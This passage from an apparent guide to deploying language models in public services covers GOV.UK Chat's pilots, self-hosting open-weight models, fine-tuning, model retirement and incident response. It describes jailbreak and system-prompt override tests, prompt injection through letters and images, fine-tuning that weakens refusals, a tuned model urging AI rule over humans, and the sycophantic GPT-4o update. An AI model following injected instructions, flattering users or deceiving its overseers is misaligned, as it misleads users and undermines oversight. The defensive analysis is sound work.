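| Unannounced release in the app, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions by mid-May |
| Official launch in the app, 14 May 2026 | Open to all app users |

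The trials were useful partly because the team could accept failures that it wouldn't accept in a public service. When it added the output filter for the first closed pilot, it was prepared to let some inappropriate answers through. During the website pilot, it found that some people received no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so it enabled the system to respond with clarifying questions. By March 2026, GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

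That figure affects how to interpret the 90% accuracy score. If the score covers only the questions that GOV.UK Chat answers, then out of 100 suitable questions, 12 get no answer, about 9 get an answer that falls short of GDS's standard, and about 79 get a good one. For a government service, giving no answer is often better than giving a substandard one, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

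A follow-up survey of app users provides weaker evidence. In it, 73% found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied, but the app study analysed only 45 responses, so those percentages are equivalent to 33 and 29 people.

GDS also counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the system in the two pilots and reported that its safeguards stopped them all. By the same formula as before, stopping 508 attempts is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.6%. The count is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it would not include attacks that nobody noticed. DSIT does not claim that the system is secure against every attack, and reports that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave the same caveat after examining it.

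The institute also helped the team with its safeguards and hostile testing, as did Anthropic, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A benefits office with an ordinary API account couldn't expect this much help from the model's developer.

In March 2026, the Government Digital Service announced that the pilots had made it confident enough to widen access. It said the accuracy scores were in line with industry benchmarks and higher than those of widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. IMDA recommends this kind of comparison, but the announcement doesn't give the other assistants' scores or a pass mark set in advance. Without a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether 90% was the target or just the score when the team felt ready.

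An average across all topics can also hide weak performance on one of them. In the month the GOV.UK chatbot launched, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked it a series of common tax questions and found the answers less than 90% accurate, though the group acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than the government's (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026).

GOV.UK Chat correctly told LITRG that £5,000 of bank interest was below the level at which savings income alone requires a tax return. But when LITRG asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would arise. In fact, the tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. None of the safeguards described above is designed to catch this kind of error. The answer contained nothing abusive or political, and it would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the rule.

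Another answer was misleading because of the order of its facts. LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment. The reply began with a confident "No", and only later suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold. The threshold is £35,000 of total income, so a small second income could make the "No" wrong. A grader who reads the whole answer might reasonably pass it, but many users will stop after the first sentence. The GOV.UK Chat team could have graders mark the opening sentence separately and tell the model to begin with any condition that might change the answer.

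In August 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental. New users see three screens explaining what it is for, that it can make mistakes, and how GDS uses their conversations. Users had told the designers that it felt more capable than they expected from a government chatbot. The designers took this partly as a warning, because impressed users may be less likely to open its links, and they tried not to overstate what it can do.

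Offering GOV.UK Chat through the app has limited how many people its remaining errors can reach. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch. They have to opt in to use the chatbot. GDS planned to begin testing ways to offer it on the GOV.UK website later in 2026. The same error rate would mislead many more people there because the website has a far larger audience.

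## Locally run models: taking over the developer's tests and safeguards

An organisation that runs its own model can change the model itself, which the GOV.UK Chat team cannot do. But it also takes over work that a developer does for its API customers, such as testing new versions and watching for abuse.

The amount of work depends on what the organisation does with the model. The benefits office could try a model on a workstation, host an open-weight model as the developer released it, fine-tune one on its own examples, or train one from scratch.

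| What the office does | What it can still take from a developer | What passes to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes on a workstation | Published test results, as a guide to which model to try | Checking where the download came from, securing the machine, keeping the prototype away from live cases |
| Hosts an unaltered model | Safety training, and test results for that exact version | Filters, abuse monitoring, security, updates and shutdown |
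| Fine-tunes a model | Earlier results as a baseline only | All of the above, plus new tests of refusals, bias and general ability after each round of training |
| Trains a model from scratch | Nothing | All of the above, plus the choice of training data, safety training and documentation |

Fine-tuning also creates a privacy problem. Models can memorise parts of their training text, as ChatGPT had with the song lyrics in the Munich case. If the office trains a model on 10,000 real letters, the model might give one claimant's new address to a caseworker who has no right to open her file. Correcting the file's permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the address would be in the model.

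Few benefits offices will train a large model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is over $4 million, excluding the cost of choosing the data and testing the result. A small specialised model would cost far less, but the office would still have to teach it what to refuse.

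### What an organisation doesn't get with the download

An open-weight model is a very large file of numbers. The numbers encode whatever the developer trained into the model, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer's filters, monitoring staff and other services do not come with the file.

OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card, not a system card, because other organisations will build the systems around the models. OpenAI warns that in some contexts these organisations "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in its own products and API.

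The first missing protection is the provider's content filter. The office has to build its own, as it would on top of an API, but with no backup if it fails. It could use another open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the customer writes and shows the reasoning behind each decision, according to Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. The office could then explicitly permit letters about domestic violence, but it would have a second model to host and test.

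Abuse monitoring disappears as well, because no outside company reads the prompts. This is good for claimants' privacy, but if a clerk uses the model to write threatening messages to a neighbour, nobody will find out unless the office checks its own logs.

The developer also can't update a downloaded model. Mistral, a French AI company, released the weights of its Large 4 model on 29 October 2026. According to *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a report on the German AI news site KIberblick, Mistral had noticed since the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's computer systems, and planned to tighten the safeguards over the following months. Organisations that host Large 4 themselves will get those improvements only if they install a new version.

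Finally, nobody outside the office can switch the model off. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add protections to gpt-oss or revoke access to it after release. The office therefore needs its own way to stop the service. It also needs a list of every copy of the model file, because shutting down the main server doesn't stop a copy on an analyst's laptop.

The gpt-oss models show why an office should read the model card before designing its safeguards. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI deliberately didn't train this reasoning to follow its content rules, so it can contain invented or offensive material. OpenAI tells developers not to show it to users unfiltered. In the benefits office, the reasoning might include an unfounded guess that a claimant is lying, and this would go into the log unless someone chose to exclude it.

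The models are also fairly poor at following the system prompt when a user tries to override it. In one test, the user's message tried to obtain a reply that the system prompt forbade. The larger gpt-oss model withheld the reply 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. A rule in the office's system prompt may therefore protect it less than the same rule would with a closed model. As OpenAI points out, developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist better, but this adds to the office's work.

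### The terms of two releases

Large 4 comes with an amended version of the MIT licence, a short, permissive standard licence. Organisations may run the model internally, alter it and build it into products. They need a separate agreement only if they are in the business of giving others largely unrestricted access to a hosted model. A benefits office running Large 4 for its own caseworkers wouldn't need one, but an office planning to charge neighbouring offices for access should ask Mistral first.

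Amazon attached more conditions to Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) presented the release as a way to put customers "in control of their AI", on their own hardware and with their own data. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the licence requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users when customers use the model for consequential decisions in fields such as credit, employment and law. Amazon also states that it did not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

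Assessing eligibility for benefits is one of those uses. An office in the EU that built such a system on Ergo would need evidence that the system was accurate and robust, and Ergo's developer has said in advance that it has none for that purpose. The developer is at least open about this, and a general-purpose developer that said nothing would probably have no such evidence either.

Ergo's licence forbids customers from deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards. KIberblick found that altered versions without those safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the original. An engineer could download one by mistake, since the names can be similar. The office should record exactly where it got its copy and check that the file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, matches the one on the developer's page.

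Hardware requirements may rule out a model before its licence does. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's newest data-centre processors, or eight of a slightly older type. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight. The smaller gpt-oss model can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have, so an office with a limited budget will be tempted to start with it.

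### Safety figures from a developer and from a government

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, averaged over three public test sets. It found that four other developers' open-weight models refused between 51% and 94%. The comparison could help an office choose a model, but Mistral ran the tests itself and they cover only one type of harm.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an independent evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI also planted instructions to divert simulated agents from their tasks. Agents running on the same DeepSeek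 model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on leading American models.

The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look worse than American ones, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. Mistral's tests offer some support for the American result, because a later DeepSeek model refused only 51% of the hacking requests, but Mistral is a competitor too. The 94% applies to people trying to break the model, which most caseworkers are not trying to do.

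Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a downloaded model's safety training as an office's main safeguard. The second finding is more worrying for a benefits office, because its system reads letters from the public and anyone can put an instruction in a letter. Limiting what the system can do, for example by letting it draft text but not change records, works even when the model follows such an instruction.

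### Self-hosting at the Department for Business and Trade

*Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how Britain's Department for Business and Trade hosts open-weight models. Its analysts wanted to use powerful models on material they couldn't send to a public tool, such as sensitive trade negotiations and personal data from businesses. They hoped to sort the articles of trade agreements by topic, extract structured data from long documents, and analyse consultation responses and parliamentary debates.

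Some teams were already running open models, but only on ordinary processors, which were too slow for larger models. The department set up models on graphics processors in its private section of Amazon's cloud. These models run inside an internal data platform that is cut off from the public internet and open only to authorised staff. The department chose the models by asking several project teams what they needed, and wrote a software package to help analysts use them.

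Fifteen people took part in the first trial. Lambert reports strong engagement, positive feedback and no critical issues. The department monitors how much people use the models, mainly to manage costs, and shares the machines between teams because the processors are expensive.

These arrangements deal well with the department's original problem of keeping its data inside, but they are much weaker evidence about the outputs. Lambert gives no accuracy figures and describes no tests of what the models refuse, though a short blog post might not mention them. As in the Copilot trials, satisfied users can miss errors. The department could measure accuracy by having two people sort a random sample of 200 consultation responses by hand and comparing their results with the model's.

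Lambert also mentions that the team was trying to run larger models on smaller machines and assessing how much this reduced performance. This is a sensible way to save on hardware, but it can change the model that the team has tested.

### Testing again when the model changes

*AI Insights* requires teams that build a prototype on a small model and then release the service on a larger one to rerun the full set of tests on the larger model, and to add tests of whatever it can do that the small one couldn't. Before any change of model, teams must also profile the new model and test its attack surface, meaning all the routes by which hostile input can reach it.

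It may seem excessive to repeat every test on a model that is supposed to be better. OpenAI's results for the two sizes of gpt-oss, which it trained in much the same way and released on the same day, show why it isn't:

| Test | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to difficult requests about violent crime | 81.7% | 74.4% |
| Safe responses to difficult requests about personal data | 88.8% | 92.1% |
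| Kept the system prompt secret from a user | 83.2% | 88.1% |
| Wrong answers to short factual questions, without a search tool | 78.2% | 91.4% |

The larger model does better on violent crime and factual questions but slightly worse on personal data and on guarding the system prompt. Some of these differences may be due to chance. But an office that tested the smaller model's handling of personal data and then switched to the larger one could be relying on a result that no longer holds. (The last row doesn't mean that gpt-oss would get 78% of benefit questions wrong. OpenAI used deliberately obscure questions, and the office's system would supply the rules.)

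The additional tests depend on what is new. If the office built its prototype on gpt-oss, which reads only text, and then moved to Large 4, which also reads images, claimants' photographs of tenancy agreements would go straight to the model. The prototype's tests wouldn't cover this, so the office would have to test whether the model reads the figures correctly and whether someone could manipulate it with an instruction hidden in a picture.

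It isn't always obvious that a model has changed. Engineers often store a model's numbers less precisely to fit it onto smaller machines, which can alter its answers. The office should treat a compressed copy as a new model and test the copy it will run. Changing the settings can matter as much. The larger gpt-oss model answered 80% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting and 67% at its lowest. A team that tests on the high setting and then lowers it to save time has therefore tested a more capable version than its staff will use.

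A model's name also doesn't reliably identify the version that was tested. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, and its score on a test of computer tasks rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested "Mistral Large 4" in early October therefore tested a different model from the one whose weights were released.

### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident

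The office may decide to fine-tune its model because better instructions haven't stopped the model from leaving household changes out of its summaries. It would collect a few thousand letters with good summaries and train the model to write similar summaries. These examples would be harmless, but the training could still make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, further on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of their test requests before this training and about 16% afterwards.

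This may happen because developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its parameters, and further training changes those same parameters. If every new example shows the model complying with a request, it learns to comply. Stanford HAI, a university institute whose researchers worked on the study, described customisation as "fundamentally at odds" with the original model's guardrails. The researchers also found the problem in closed models, which some developers let customers fine-tune through an API.

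Llama 2 is now very old, and later work suggests that the damage depends partly on how carefully people fine-tune the model. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Minseon Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on similar harmless collections. By choosing better training settings, they reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% and kept the models useful. They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which is crude because a model can apologise and then answer anyway. The result is still encouraging for an office with a skilled engineer, but less so for one that accepts its software's default settings.

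A refusal test may also miss the worst changes. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model still refused most harmful requests, but it gave disturbing replies, such as recommending that AI should rule over humans, to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code.

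The examples in that study were bad, so it doesn't show that training on good summaries has this effect. But the office might not know whether its own examples are good. If it trains the model on old summaries from its files, and many of those leave out household changes, the model will learn to leave them out too.

Fine-tuning on this scale is far below the EU's threshold for becoming the provider of a new model, so the office can't rely on that rule to prompt a retest.

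### Comparing the same 500 requests before and after

The best way to find out what fine-tuning has done is to send the same harmful requests to the original model and the tuned one, and compare the responses in pairs. The office can take the requests from public collections such as StrongREJECT, which both OpenAI and Mistral use. Suppose it sends 500, and the original model refuses 490 of them and the tuned model 455:

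| | Tuned model refuses | Tuned model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model refuses | 452 | 38 | 490 |
| Original model answers | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

In the totals, the refusal rate has dropped from 98% to 91%. A manager who has just seen much better summaries might accept that.

The 38 requests in the top row are more informative, because the model used to refuse them and now answers them. Staff can read them to see what kinds of harm they involve, which the totals don't show. If they are spread over every kind of harm, the training has probably weakened refusals in general, and gentler training might help. If 30 of them are for ways to trace or intimidate a particular person, the problem is much more urgent, since the office holds the addresses of people who are hiding from violent partners.

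Totals can hide the loss completely, because new refusals offset new answers in the count without making those answers any less dangerous. Another model might refuse 450 requests both before and after tuning, even though it had started to answer 38 dangerous requests and to refuse 38 others.

The pairs also show whether chance could explain the change. Only 41 requests got a different response from the tuned model, 38 in one direction and 3 in the other. If the training had made no difference, each of the 41 would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of three or fewer new refusals would then be:

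(1 + 41 + 820 + 10,660) / 2⁴¹ ≈ 0.000000005

That is about one in 190 million. The four numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three new refusals among 41 requests. The calculation again assumes that the requests are independent.

Responses vary between runs, so the result for any single request is less certain than the overall result. The office can estimate this variation by running the original model twice. If four of its 500 responses change between the two runs, a few of the 38 are probably due to chance as well. Sending each of the 38 requests to the tuned model several more times would show which ones it reliably answers.

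The office could then add examples of refusals to the training data, train for less time, put a stronger filter in front of the model, or give up on tuning. Whichever it chooses, it should repeat the test with requests it hasn't used before, because a model trained on those 38 may have learned to refuse only them. It should also check that the model still summarises genuine letters about violence, debt and suicide.

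How much the 38 matter depends on who can use the model. If only caseworkers can, few of them will type a harmful request. If tuning has also cut serious errors in the summaries from 3% to 1%, an office that handles 12,000 letters a month will have 240 fewer bad summaries each month. The office could reasonably accept some of the 38 in return, provided that it keeps a filter and reads its logs. The same decision would be reckless if the office later put the tuned model behind a public chatbot, so whoever approves the model should write down which use the approval covers.

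### Whether local control is worth the work

Privacy is the best reason to run a model locally, and it was the main reason at the Department for Business and Trade. A contract with a cloud provider can offer much of the same protection with far less work, but not always all of it. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, doesn't store customers' Ergo prompts or train on them, according to KIberblick. But a customer in Frankfurt can use Ergo on that service only through a global system that may send requests to data centres anywhere in the world. An office that must keep claimants' letters in one country would have to choose a different model or host Ergo itself.

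Running a model locally also lets an office keep a fixed version. Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025 and marked it as deprecated on 31 October 2026, less than 11 months later. A customer who uses such a model through the developer's service has to plan for its withdrawal, while an office with its own copy can run the same file for years and keep its test results valid. However, any faults in the file also remain. The training data for gpt-oss ends in June 2024, so without other sources the model has no information about benefit rules introduced since then, and the gap grows every year.

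Inspecting an open-weight model has limited value because the model is still mostly opaque. Its training data may also be undisclosed, as NVIDIA's page for Large 3 lists it. The practical benefit of running a model locally is that the office can investigate a failure afterwards. Microsoft couldn't reproduce the false football match in the West Midlands Police report. An office with the same model file and settings and a full log of the request would have a much better chance of reproducing an error like that, and could then change one part at a time until the error disappeared.

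These advantages depend on having people who can use them. The UK Government's Playbook warns that building bespoke systems and training models takes different specialist skills from using a ready-trained model through an API. The benefits office would need people to run the machines, follow security news, maintain the filters, design the tests and judge the results. More than one person would need to understand the system, because if its only engineer left, nobody could safely update the model. Caseworkers would probably keep using it because it still produced summaries.

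It makes sense for most offices to begin with an API and move to local hosting only if they can't otherwise protect the data or keep a stable version of the model. An office that hosts a model should start with an unaltered one and improve the system prompt and document search before changing the model itself. Prompt and search changes can also go wrong, but the office can reverse them in minutes, and they leave the developer's safety training intact.

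## After release: updates, faults and who must act

An office that hosts its own model can keep it unchanged, but with public tools, embedded applications and API-based systems, someone else can replace or withdraw the model the office tested.

### How a tested system changes

Replacing the model is the most obvious way to make old test results unreliable, but other changes can do so too. A supplier may switch on a new feature, or the office may load this year's rules. OpenAI's *Model release notes* warn ChatGPT users that the company will keep adjusting how long its models think before answering, a setting that made a large difference to gpt-oss. Unlike the 20 caseworkers from the pilot, the 200 who join later don't know where the assistant is weak. Claimants may also start writing their letters with chatbots, and four tidy pages of generated text may be unlike anything in the test set.

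The office is best placed to notice changes in its own documents, staff and letters, whichever mode it uses. For changes to the model, the position varies:

| Mode | Who learns of the change first | Who can delay it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tool | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Embedded application | Developer, then supplier, then the office if the contract requires notice | Supplier, until the developer retires the old version | Supplier, until the same date |
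| API-based system | Developer, then the office | Office, until the retirement date | Office, until the retirement date |
| Locally hosted system | Office | Office | Office, if it kept the old file |

The API row applies when the office's application uses a fixed version of the model, usually one with a date in its name. A name ending in "latest" may refer to a different model next month.

### Sixty days to replace a model

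Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes four stages for its models. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, it told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days later.

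A benefits office using that model would have to rerun its tests on a replacement, correct the system prompt and get approval over the Christmas period. Anthropic's newer models also return an error if an application sets the temperature to anything but the default, so an office that had set it to zero to reduce variation would have to remove the setting and test without it.

These dates don't apply everywhere. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own schedule, so GOV.UK Chat, which uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, can't rely on Anthropic's. A supplier may also withdraw a model before its developer does. According to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, the data company planned to drop Claude Opus 4 on 1 May 2026, six weeks before Anthropic retired it. It also planned to drop OpenAI's two gpt-oss models that day. Their weights are open, but a customer has lasting control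 over them only if it hosts them itself.

How much notice customers get can depend heavily on how they access a model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would remove GPT-4o 15 days later, on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). API customers kept access for much longer, and in October OpenAI announced that the two remaining dated versions of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027.

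That was three months' notice. OpenAI had already promised on its *Deprecations* page to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance required a faster timetable, and the October listing gave no such reason. A thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". An office would be wise to test a second model in advance, since a provider may not keep to its published minimum notice period.

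Microsoft has a separate timetable for the models it sells through Azure. It sets a retirement date 18 months after launch but reserves the right to retire a model at shorter notice in an emergency. The Home Office's asylum tool uses GPT-4o. Whichever timetable applies, the department can't assume that the tool's 9% error rate will hold when the model is replaced.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

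Some updates change a model's behaviour without changing its name. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. If a caseworker had said she thought a template letter covered every household change and asked whether it did, the model would probably have been more likely to agree.

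OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept this behaviour in check.

OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured excessive agreement, and OpenAI released it. The users' approval was weak evidence because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged excessive agreement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals were so different from the ones it wanted.

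By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An organisation using ChatGPT would have had to notice the problem itself, and could then have done little except tell staff to stop using the tool. OpenAI made the change in ChatGPT, so an application that called a dated version through the API would probably have kept using the older model.

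OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. The office should still run its own small test every week, perhaps 20 invented questions with known answers. In at least one, the caseworker should confidently state something false, to see whether the model corrects it.

### Six errors before an update, fourteen after

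Suppose the supplier of the office's embedded assistant replaces the model. Before the update, the office found serious errors in 6 of 200 summaries. It now samples another 200 letters and finds serious errors in 14 of their summaries. If those rates are right, the number of summaries with serious errors has risen from 360 to 840 a month.

The increase could still be due to chance. If the update made no difference, the best estimate of the error rate is 20 in 400, or 5%. The usual test divides the observed gap by the typical size of chance gaps between two samples of this size:

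(0.07 − 0.03) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.84

A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time by chance (*p* ≈ 0.07). An exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives about 0.11. Both values are above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the supplier can fairly reply that the office hasn't proved any deterioration.

That reply shouldn't reassure the office much. The results are compatible with anything from almost no change to an increase of about eight percentage points. With a sample this size, the office would also miss a real rise from 3% to 7% more than half the time. To detect such a rise 80% of the time, it would need roughly 460 letters from before the update and 460 from after.

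The office can act before proving that the update caused the errors, because the observed rate of 7% already shows that the current product misses the 5% pass mark. While it investigates, it should stop using the assistant for letters that arrive with a change-of-circumstances form and ask the supplier to restore the old version. Caseworkers should read all remaining letters in full before replying. This will slow them down for a few weeks, but the alternative may be another 480 bad summaries a month. If the office can't spare the staff time, it should turn the assistant off.

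A better test is also available. The fresh letters may have been harder than the old ones, for instance because they arrived just after the annual rent increases. The office still has the original 200 letters, the lists of important facts and the old summaries, so it can put those letters through the new version and compare the results in pairs. Suppose the new version again makes 14 serious errors, on five of the original six letters and nine others. Ten letters now have a different result, nine of them worse. The coin-toss calculation used earlier for fine-tuning, this time counting uneven splits in both directions, gives a probability of:

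2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

The totals are the same as before, but the evidence is stronger because differences between letters no longer affect the comparison. In an API-based system, it might still favour the old model if the office had adjusted its system prompt to suit those letters.

### What to do about a bad output

Monitoring may find a fault, but so may a single complaint. Suppose the claimant phones in June because the office told her in May that she had nothing to repay and has now sent her a bill. The summary of her letter had left out her son. The office should take six steps:

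1. Contain the fault. The office stops using the assistant for letters like hers, or for all letters if it can't tell which are affected, and holds any unsent replies. It should already know what it can switch off without help. For agents, the Coalition for Secure AI gives an example target of ten seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation, which an office that has to email its supplier can't meet.

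2. Keep the logs. Before anyone changes the system prompt, somebody copies the request, the draft and the version details. With an embedded application, the office asks the supplier to suspend routine deletion. With a public tool, the prompt and answer that the caseworker saved may be the only record.

3. Find the part that failed. If the son is missing from the text that reached the model, a filter or another part of the application removed him. If he is in that text but not in the summary, the problem is in the prompt or the model. If he is in the summary but not in the reply, the office should look at the drafting and the caseworker's check. A buyer of an embedded application may see only the letter and the summary, and need the supplier to examine the rest.

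4. Notify whoever can fix it. This is the provider of a public tool, the supplier of an embedded application, or the developer if an API model is at fault. For a locally hosted system, it is usually the office's own engineers. A short example with invented names that reproduces the fault is more useful than a general complaint.

5. Tell the people affected. The office searches its logs for similar letters and writes first to anyone who could lose money or miss a deadline. If the fault exposed personal data, UK law generally gives the office 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

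6. Retest before switching the assistant back on. The office reruns the whole test set, adds the claimant's letter with her details changed, and tries several variations of it.

Containing a fault can destroy the evidence of its cause. The quickest repair is often to edit the system prompt, but if nobody saved the old one, the office may never reproduce the error. Switching the system off stops the harm and leaves the evidence intact. Under EU law, providers of high-risk systems must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

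### A prompt injection with four accountable parties

Sometimes more than one party has to act. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, a prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) gets past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. The middle column below gives the coalition's division of accountability, and the last column suggests what each party could do about it:

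| Party | Accountable for | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to injection, and documenting known weaknesses | Train a more resistant version, which may take months |
| Platform provider | Protections such as keeping customers' processes separate | Check whether the attack reached other customers |
| Application developer | Input checks, guardrails and limits on the data the chatbot can reach | Cut the database connection immediately |
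| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and incident procedures | Turn off the chatbot and tell the people affected |

The coalition's division of responsibilities covers who must fix each control, but not who should act first. In this case, the application developer and the deploying organisation should act first, because removing the chatbot's access to the records stops it from revealing them. The platform may have nothing to fix, since keeping customers separate doesn't stop a chatbot from reading its own operator's database.

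If the benefits office had built the chatbot on an API, it would be the application developer as well as the deploying organisation, and would have to do both urgent jobs. If it had bought the chatbot, the supplier would have to repair the access controls, but the office would still have to explain why it had connected claimants' addresses to a public chatbot.

A separate table in the framework makes the customer accountable for user input under every cloud arrangement. This seems harsh when the user is an attacker, because the buyer of a finished product usually can't filter hostile messages itself. It is still fair to expect an organisation that opens a chatbot to the public to plan for them.

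### Incidents that developers must report

Two American states now require developers to report certain incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

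- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve conduct such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The invented football match, Air Canada's advice on fares and the GPT-4o update don't fit any of these definitions. Nor does a summary that leaves out the claimant's son, even if the same fault affects thousands of letters.

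California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. In both states, the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the Act gives individuals no right to sue (New York State Senate's *S. 8828*).

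The EU's rules are more relevant to the benefits office's problems. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A benefits system that discriminated against claimants from one ethnic group could therefore qualify, but an isolated omission probably wouldn't. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Article 73 formally applies from August 2026, but the high-risk rules for benefits systems don't apply until December 2027, so these duties are unlikely to affect the office before then.

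Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Routes for everyone else

Most wrong or biased outputs fall outside these laws, so a deployer has to rely mainly on its contract and the supplier's support desk. It can also contact the model's developer directly. California law and New York's Act both require frontier developers to publish a way to contact them when they release a new model, but neither requires them to fix ordinary errors. If a supplier ignores a serious fault, the deployer can stop using the product or, where its contract allows, warn other customers.

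Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. California already has an online portal for this, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In both states, officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. A claimant who submitted her incorrect letter would probably hear nothing, because the error isn't a critical safety incident.

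She would do better using the routes that predate generative AI. In Britain, she can ask the office to reconsider its decision and then appeal to a tribunal, though she often has only a month to begin. She needs to show that the decision is wrong, but she doesn't have to show that a model caused the mistake. If the office holds inaccurate data about her, she can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. She can also complain to an ombudsman about poor service, and if she suspects discrimination, she can seek advice on a claim under equality law.

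That helps her, but it can also hide the cause from the office. Claimants usually can't tell whether a model handled their letters, so complaints staff should check the log whenever a letter turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, the office may mistake errors caused by one update for carelessness by individual caseworkers.
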